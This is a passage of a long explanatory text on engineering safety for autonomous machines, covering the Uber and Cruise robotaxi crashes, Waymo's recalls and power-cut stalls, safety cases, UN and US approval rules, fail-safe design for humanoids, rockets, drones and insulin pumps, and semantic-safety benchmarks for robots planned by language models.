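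Testers can use the Good–Turing formula from statistics to estimate roughly how often they will meet hazards they haven't seen before. The chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of unusual encounters. If testers have recorded 10,000 unusual encounters, including 200 kinds seen only once, that chance is about 2%. The estimate holds only if later encounters come from the same mix, so the testers would have to start again in a new city.

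### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo SUV with Uber's own driving system and a human operator behind the wheel, was travelling at about 20 metres a second (44 miles an hour). *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), includes the system's record of what it detected.

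| Seconds before impact | The system classified Herzberg as | It predicted that she would |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | (no prediction) |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | A vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | A vehicle | Travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object, alternately | Travel along the next lane or stay still |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Stay still |
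| 2.5 | A bicycle | Travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Move into the car's path |

The system reported no faults. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions, so it kept tracking her without working out that she was moving steadily into the car's path.

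This mistake left too little time to stop. Uber had limited how hard the system could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how fast the braking could build up. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of collision and could have stopped within those limits in about 42 metres. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time within those limits.

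It then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the delay the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system gave her no warning that the delay had begun. When the second was over, the car still could not avoid a crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

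The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. But even partial braking would have helped, and the NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of protection.

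The operator was the remaining fallback, but her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing causes. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). The division that tested the cars also had no formal safety plan.

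Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Afterward, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and made Volvo's emergency braking available while the computer drives. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### The safety case

If Uber had written down why it thought its tests were safe, someone could have challenged the assumption that the operator would be watching. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes that developers must address, and requires an independent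 assessment of the safety case. It does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark.

A short case for the warehouse robot might begin like this:

- **Claim:** In this warehouse, the robot hits a person no more than once in 1,000 years.
- **Argument:** The planner steers toward a person no more than 36 times a year. The scanner fails to stop the robot in no more than 1 in 36,500 of those cases. Nothing makes both fail together.
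- **Evidence:** Logs of every time the scanner stopped the robot support the first part of the argument, and 109,500 staged approaches without a failure support the second. For the third, the developers have wiring diagrams that show separate sensors and power supplies.

An assessor should find the evidence for the third part weak, because a wiring diagram does not show what happens on an oily floor. The developers could run braking tests on oil and reduce the robot's speed. They could instead limit the claim to floors that staff have inspected that day, but would then need evidence that the inspections happen.

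UL 4600 also requires developers to keep testing the claims after release, using measurements called safety performance indicators. If the scanner has to stop the robot 20 times in a month, the first part of the argument is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. In Tempe, a suitable indicator would have been how often operators looked away from the road, which a camera inside the car was already recording.

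Critics, including Leveson, argue that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft missed the serious fire hazard that led to the loss of an aircraft and the deaths of 14 people in 2006. An official review in 2009 blamed this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Independent assessors reduce this bias if they have the time and expertise to look for evidence that the system is unsafe.

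### Waymo's criteria and crash record

Waymo published guidelines for approving new software releases in 2025. Reviewers use results from several kinds of test, including staged collision-avoidance scenarios and crash rates predicted by simulation, to decide whether the remaining risk is reasonable. The guidelines describe what to assess but do not set numerical limits that an outsider could check.

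Waymo compares its software's collision avoidance with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and never looks away from the road. In a 2022 study, its researchers simulated 16 situations reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona. The model driver avoided a collision in 10 of them and Waymo's software in 12.

Waymo used the same kind of model in its defence after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. NHTSA (2026) records that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked to below 6 miles an hour before hitting the child, whereas the model driver would have hit the child at about 14. This comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful driver might already have slowed down because of the other children and double-parked cars nearby.

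Waymo's crash record is its strongest evidence of safety. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crashes in 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same cities.

| Outcome | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection crashes between vehicles with any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Intersection crashes between vehicles with an airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |
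| All crashes with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |

In December 2025, Waymo said its cars had one-twelfth as many crashes that injured pedestrians as human drivers did (Bloomberg, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

Koopman objects that these results do not show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would prove little. He also argues that an average can hide a risk that falls mainly on one group, such as children or wheelchair users. In a 2024 paper, he and William Widen wrote that a low overall crash rate does not excuse driving that would be negligent in a human.

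Another common objection is that Waymo does its own comparisons, and that the figures for human drivers depend on how many minor crashes go unreported. A joint study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by using liability claims instead of crash reports. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than would be expected from human drivers. Supporters also point to the harm of waiting. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that cars released earlier might improve faster and save more lives overall, but also that a backlash after early crashes could stop the industry.

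There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers. That evidence does not rule out a dangerous behavior that has not yet injured anyone, or one that the next software release might introduce.

### Approval under the UN rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 can also serve countries that do not require this approval, such as the United States.

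Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the new rules would take effect in about a month. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

Manufacturers seeking approval under these rules will have to do five things:

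1. Pass an audit of their safety management, from design until the last car leaves service.
2. Present a safety case showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
3. Support it with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and show that each test environment is credible. For a simulator, this means evidence that its results match reality.
4. Show that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.
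5. Monitor the cars after release and report on their safety.

*Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, records a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits software that changes often and meets situations that no fixed test would cover. It also makes the authorities' job harder, because they have to judge an argument written by people who know the system much better than they do. China's representative said her country's own rules would add more detailed provisions.

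The standard of a "competent and careful" driver can be interpreted in different ways. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers interpret it using a model driver, a set of expected behaviours or a combination, provided that they explain the choice. Two manufacturers could therefore meet different standards.

The standard is probably stricter than the average human driving record, which includes crashes by drunk drivers. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes. Leaving those crashes out would lower the human benchmark to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles and raise the distance in the zero-failure test from 275 million miles to about 466 million.

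Monitoring after release also depends on which events manufacturers must report. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a draft guide to the rules, includes thresholds for deciding this. If only crashes count, a car could break the same traffic law every week without its manufacturer having to report it.

### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers can sell a car without a regulator's approval if they certify that it meets the federal safety standards, which mostly cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and demand a recall.

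On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that they met every applicable federal safety standard. The same day, NHTSA opened a query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the technical data behind the certification and how far it relied on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply to the car.

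The query is about Tesla's certification of the vehicle. A satisfactory answer would not show that the software can drive safely, which is the main subject of a safety case under the UN rules. The United States supported those rules, and its representative said in January 2026 that the country planned to publish the draft global regulation for public comment.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until it has finished loading. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving so many miles.

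Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, and for a long time it caused no problems around buses. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software might treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive the car on to clear the way.

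Two functions that were each reasonable had combined badly, though nothing had broken. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July, but the fault first appeared on the road in September, so those miles provided no evidence of it. The crash record could not reveal it either, because no car hit anyone. A count of illegal passes would have shown it, and Waymo's monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

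The incidents continued after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had updated the software. In a letter that NHTSA published, Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's message. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update. The district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test in a car park, and reported two or three more violations afterwards.

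At least one later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus. Correcting how the car predicts a bus's movements would not prevent a remote worker's mistake.

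On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential, so outsiders can't compare the incident rates before and after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, confirms the main facts. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

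Waymo has had to correct other behaviour by narrowing where its cars may drive. In April 2026 it tightened their weather limits after finding that they might enter standing water on faster roads, and it began work on a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems that could enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, 2026). In November, California barred its cars from state freeways after three had driven into restricted construction zones, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice, once for entering closed freeway lanes and once for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

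## 2018 to 2026: machines for which stopping is not safe

Most protective functions for robots and trains stop the machine. This works if the machine can stop and stay stopped without hurting anyone, but many machines cannot.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air. A car can stop on a motorway within seconds, but the vehicles behind may then hit it. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls when someone cuts the power. People with type 1 diabetes who use an insulin pump usually have no other source of insulin. If the pump stops, acids called ketones build up in their blood and can become life-threatening within hours. If the pump delivers too much insulin, their blood sugar can fall dangerously low even sooner.

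### Designing for what happens after a fault

Engineers have three main designs to choose from:

- **Fail-safe:** the machine stops after a fault, as a train does when a track circuit loses power.
- **Fail-operational:** the machine keeps working after a fault, at least for long enough to reach a safe state.
- **Graded fallback:** the machine goes to the least harmful state that it can still reach.

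A twin-engine airliner is fail-operational, because it can fly to an airport on one engine. Suppose each engine fails once in 100,000 hours and the nearest airport is up to three hours away. One engine fails in about 2 of every 100,000 flight hours, and the other then has a 3 in 100,000 chance of failing before the aircraft lands. That gives 0.6 double failures in a billion flight hours, which is just within the limit that regulators set for catastrophic failures. With the nearest airport ten hours away, the figure would be 2 in a billion. Regulators therefore limit how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport.

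The multiplication again assumes independent failures. In January 2008, both engines of a British Airways Boeing 777 lost power within seconds of each other because ice in the fuel system had restricted their fuel supply, and the aircraft landed short of the runway at Heathrow.

Graded fallback is cheaper because it doesn't need a duplicate of every part. If the warehouse robot's planner crashes, the robot might drive to a parking bay, pull over to the side of the aisle, or stop where it is. The parking bay is the best place, but a worse fault leaves fewer good options, because reaching the bay takes working sensors, steering and a map, while stopping on the spot takes only brakes.

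*Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. A car with a broken axle or a failed steering actuator may be unable to park, so it makes a controlled stop along its path. If several redundant sensors contradict each other, the car stops in place. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) covers two basic kinds of such manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. It also includes test methods and rules for how a car may start moving again.

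### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

A graded fallback can make things worse if the machine misjudges its situation. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing a road against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from an investigation report that Cruise commissioned.

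| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 miles an hour |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.3 | The car correctly classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
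| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 miles an hour and records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about six metres |

Cruise's cars pulled out of traffic after many collisions and stayed where they were after others. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

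The designers had assumed that the car would know what it had hit, but the software that classified collisions relied on the car's tracking of nearby objects just before impact. The car was already losing track of the pedestrian because its bodywork partly hid her from its laser sensors. The fallback therefore depended on the same failing perception as the planner. A camera on the car's left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

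A cautious designer would have required much more certainty that nobody was underneath before letting the car move. Suppose leaving a car in its lane after a collision leads to another serious injury 1 time in 1,000, because someone drives into it, and moving the car with a person underneath always does. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. A car that has just hit something it classified as a pedestrian, and then lost track of it, can't establish that the chance is that low.

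Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged the designers to make the car clear the road quickly.

Cruise updated the collision software and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed still. It recalled all 950 copies of its driverless system and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could occur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving would probably not have revealed such a rare fault. A track test with a dummy under the car could have, but someone would have had to think of it first. Cruise staff described the scenario to investigators in terms like "insane hypothetical".

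California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, after saying that the company had not told it about the dragging. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) noted that Cruise had ceased operations. Cruise never returned to driverless service, so there is no road record to show whether the update was enough.

### The San Francisco power cut

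Two years later, waiting for a person also failed as a fallback for Waymo. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Other cars stopped, and *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of them standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

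According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's public utilities regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume, and answers took longer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

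A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose remote workers can answer 60 requests a minute and 75 arrive. After 20 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes to reach the front of the queue.

Waymo had introduced the confirmations when its fleet was smaller. They work well if cars run into difficulty at different times, because one car waiting at a junction is only a nuisance. The power cut made hundreds of cars request help at once. It also affected mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and remote help depends on a working connection. An earthquake could do both on a larger scale, when ambulances most need clear roads.

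Waymo told the regulator that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars by hand. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that a Waymo representative had earlier acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency workers. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Reuters that the incident showed the need to regulate remote operation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

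Waymo made two main changes. An alert now warns its staff when requests about dark signals surge, and staff can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The second change should prevent queues, but it removes a human check at some junctions. Whether that is safe depends on how often the remote workers caught mistakes.

In April 2026, California adopted new rules to implement a 2024 law. The rules require companies to answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds and let local officials electronically close an area to driverless cars, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave. Cities gain some control over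 where the cars go, but a car that is waiting for an answer may not be able to leave.

San Diego's public transport agency cited the power cut when it opposed Waymo's expansion, because stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, since the DMV decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The commission asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions and approved the expansion in August.

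After the changes that followed the power cut, groups of Waymo cars still got stuck in other situations. On 4 July 2026, traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of them in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars got stuck on streets flooded by a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

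### What the UN rules require

Driverless cars have long had a "minimal risk condition" as their fallback state. The term comes from the engineering society SAE, which, Koopman notes, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Under this definition, the risk does not have to be minimal, or even low. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes an earlier proposal to replace the single condition with a hierarchy that depends on circumstances, which would be a form of graded fallback.

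UN Regulation No. 185 uses the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". It sets out when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Proposed UNECE guidance would fill part of this gap. Under it, the vehicle should be stopped with its parking brake on and possibly its hazard lights flashing. Acceptable places could include the vehicle's own lane, the hard shoulder, a road off the motorway or the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on what the vehicle can still do.

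These places carry very different risks. According to UNECE, SAE objected on 26 April 2026 to how the rules would treat them. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. They also would not have to report conflicts with other road users along the way.

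A car that comes to a controlled stop across a tram track would therefore count as a success under this item, unless it caused a crash or another event that the manufacturer had to report. A regulator who saw only the reported failures could conclude that the fallback almost always worked.

SAE's separate proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have the guidance state that every automated system must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules when it leaves its operating domain, whether or not a person is available to take over. The drafters were still amending the fallback requirements shortly before the vote in June, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments* (2026).

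California's two-minute rule is one way to make bad stops reportable. It is based on how long a car is stuck, so nobody has to decide whether the place was safe. But two minutes on a quiet side street counts the same as two minutes in front of a fire station, so a useful record would also need the location.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Suppose the warehouse replaces its wheeled robot with a 70-kilogram humanoid that is 1.7 metres tall and has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor. If someone cuts the humanoid's power, it falls and releases about 620 joules (70 × 9.8 × 0.9). The wheeled robot's arm carries about 2 joules when it moves at 0.63 metres a second, the speed that the chest limit allowed.

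A falling humanoid can also hit people nearby. If it falls like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands 1.7 metres away at about 7 metres a second. Someone walking toward it at 1.6 metres a second covers almost 2 metres in that time. To avoid hitting them, the humanoid would need to be about 3.7 metres away when its emergency stop was pressed.

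A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they balance on two legs, four legs or wheels. According to the proposal for it, BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the existing standards for driverless trucks, industrial robots and care robots do not deal with this hazard at industrial sites.

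In June 2026, ISO listed *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* as a committee draft out for consultation, which is an early stage. The draft applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it does not cover humanoids in homes or shops. It also excludes robots under continuous human control and hazards from loads such as acids or molten metal. A second part will cover installing the robots.

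Designers have proposed that a humanoid should kneel, squat or sit before its power goes off, much as an industrial robot in a category 1 stop brakes before losing power. Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, already has an emergency stop setting that lets it settle on the floor before cutting the motors, as well as one that cuts them at once. Lowering the humanoid's centre of mass to 0.4 metres would more than halve the energy of any later fall.

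If a fall is unavoidable, the robot can at least try to control it. In 2002, Kiyoshi Fujiwara and colleagues in Japan borrowed from judo to make a humanoid crouch as it fell and land on padded parts of its body, mainly to protect the robot. In 2009, Seung-kook Yun, Ambarish Goswami and Yoshiaki Sakagami simulated a humanoid that changed the direction of its fall by taking a step or moving its limbs, to avoid hitting a nearby person or object.

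Both approaches need working motors and a controller that can track the robot's motion. They help when the planner fails, but not when the battery or a leg motor does. They also require designers to trust the balance software, which is usually much more complex than a brake. If a humanoid needs this software to reach a safe state, the software becomes part of the protective function and must meet the same integrity level. A reserve battery could power a few seconds of kneeling, but it would not help if the software had caused the fall. Until designers can show that the software is reliable enough, keeping people out of range is easier to justify.

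### Rockets, drones and insulin pumps

Rocket engineers accept losing a rocket to protect people. If a rocket veers toward a populated area, its flight termination system shuts down the engines or breaks up the rocket with explosives while the debris can still land where few people are. Officers on the ground traditionally sent the command by radio, but many rockets now carry a computer that sends it automatically, based on the rocket's position and limits that engineers set before launch.

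The system has to work when guidance has failed, so it has its own power supply and antennas, and an autonomous version also has its own navigation sensors. This avoids the problem in the Cruise car, whose planner and fallback shared one perception system.

US launch rules require a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence for rockets whose failure could seriously endanger the public. By the zero-failure formula, demonstrating this would take about 3,000 successful tests in a row, which is impractical because each test would destroy a rocket. Engineers instead duplicate critical parts, test components under harsher vibration and temperatures than they expect in flight, fire samples from each batch of explosives, and calculate the reliability of the whole system from the results.

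Testing the components of a destruct system doesn't always show what they will do to a rocket. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship in April 2023, the explosives fired as commanded, but the rocket didn't break up until about 40 seconds later. SpaceX strengthened the system before the next flight. A false alarm also does much more damage here than in a warehouse, because it destroys a healthy rocket.

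Drone operators can use a more gradual fallback. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from an international group of aviation authorities, divides the airspace into zones. The drone normally stays inside its planned flight area. If it strays into the contingency volume around that area, the pilot or autopilot tries to recover, for example by flying it home. If it leaves the contingency volume, the pilot or an automatic system ends the flight, typically by stopping the motors. A buffer on the ground covers the area where the drone may come down.

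A simple SORA rule requires this buffer to be at least as wide as the drone is high. Suppose a drone 60 metres up is flying at 10 metres a second when its motors stop. Ignoring air resistance, it falls for 3.5 seconds and lands 35 metres further on, well inside a 60-metre buffer. A parachute that lowers it at 5 metres a second would soften the impact, but the descent would take 12 seconds, and a wind of 8 metres a second would carry the drone 96 metres in that time. Operators who add a parachute may therefore need a wider buffer.

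SORA calls the requirement to keep a drone within these limits containment. The 2019 version has a basic level and a stricter one for flights near places where a runaway drone could do more harm. At the stricter level, the chance of leaving the planned and contingency areas must be below 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, and no single failure may take the drone beyond the ground buffer. The 2024 version has three levels, and the level required depends partly on the size of the drone and how many people are nearby. Unlike the UN rules for cars, SORA requires operators to state in advance where the drone may end up.

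An insulin pump has to keep the patient alive while it recovers from a fault. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose about every five minutes, and a controller adjusts the dose. If the readings stop, the controller can no longer calculate how much insulin the patient needs.

Continuing at the last rate would be risky. Suppose a patient normally needs 1 unit of insulin an hour, and the sensor signal disappears while the controller is giving 3 after a meal. Holding that rate for four hours would deliver 8 units too many, which could cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar. Returning to 1 unit an hour might leave blood sugar too high for a while, but that usually does less harm.

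Manufacturers have therefore built in lower or time-limited insulin rates. After 20 minutes without glucose readings, the Omnipod 5 uses the lower of the patient's preset rate and the rate the controller has learned. Medtronic's 670G held a cautious rate for up to 90 minutes and then handed control back to the patient. US rules for pumps that work with separate controllers require manufacturers to test what happens when the connection drops and when it returns, including faults and commands that occur while it is down.

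Stopping altogether can be safe for a limited time. In a three-month trial with 247 people, published in 2013, Bergenstal and colleagues tested insulin pumps that paused delivery for up to two hours when glucose fell too low. The pauses cut exposure to low glucose at night by about 38% without significantly affecting longer-term glucose control. A pause with no time limit could have caused ketoacidosis in someone who slept through the alarm.

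### A general standard for failing safely

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has tried to write one standard for all such machines. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the document that authorised the project, promised procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, "on a scale from weak to strong", and instructions for improving a system that scored badly. The drafters expected to finish in 2019. *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (2021) reports that they were still discussing open issues, and gives one example from a highly regulated industry and another from a lightly regulated one.

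IEEE (2024) published the result as IEEE 7009-2024. Its official summary repeats most of the 2017 scope almost word for word, including the promise of specific methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms, but leaves out the scale and the certification procedures. In *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, the working group's chair, Wallace, describes the 45-page standard as a "requirement-based framework". The group drew partly on a collection of published research and standards, which had grown to 505 entries by the version he describes. Only 70 were empirical studies.

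A single scale would have been hard to define. A rocket's termination system can be extremely reliable, but it destroys the rocket every time it works. An insulin pump's reduced rate does little harm but is safe only for a few hours. Neither is clearly the stronger fallback. Requirements avoid this comparison, but they don't help a warehouse manager who wants to know which of two robots fails more safely. The manager would need figures for that warehouse, such as how often each robot reaches its parking bay after a fault and how often it stops in front of a fire exit.

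The same working group is now preparing IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, which covers how operators should intervene when a system in service behaves abnormally. Waymo's alert for a surge in requests is one such intervention, which came after the cars had blocked the streets.

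## 2022 to 2026: robots that plan with language models

So far, the warehouse robot has only fetched boxes. A planner built on a language model can accept almost any request, such as "clear the table in the staff kitchen". SayCan, a system that Google researchers demonstrated in 2022, chose each step by multiplying a language model's score for how useful the step would be by an estimate of how likely the robot was to complete it. Suppose moving a cardboard box from the table to the stove scores 0.9 on both. The combined score is 0.81, and SayCan may well choose the step because neither number measures harm.

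Newer systems often split the work between two models. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner from Google DeepMind that processes video, talks to people and works out the steps of a task. The planner delegates movement to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

A robot can create a hazard even when nobody is near enough to trigger its scanner or force limits, for example by putting a box on a hot stove or bleach on a food shelf. The danger comes from the combination of objects. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call avoiding such harms "semantic safety" and point out that nobody can list all the rules it involves. The setting matters too. A demolition robot can reasonably pick up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg,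 but a robot butler clearing the dining table shouldn't.

### Tests made from injury reports

Testers can't put a real child beside a robot with a chainsaw to see what happens. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, generated such scenes instead for a benchmark called ASIMOV:

1. They took a frame from videos of robots and people doing everyday jobs in homes and offices.
2. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made it.
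3. The model wrote several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each.
4. People voted on which instructions were undesirable.

Other scenarios came from hospital injury reports. In one, a school custodian has just mopped the hallway, and the model must judge whether to leave without putting up a warning sign.

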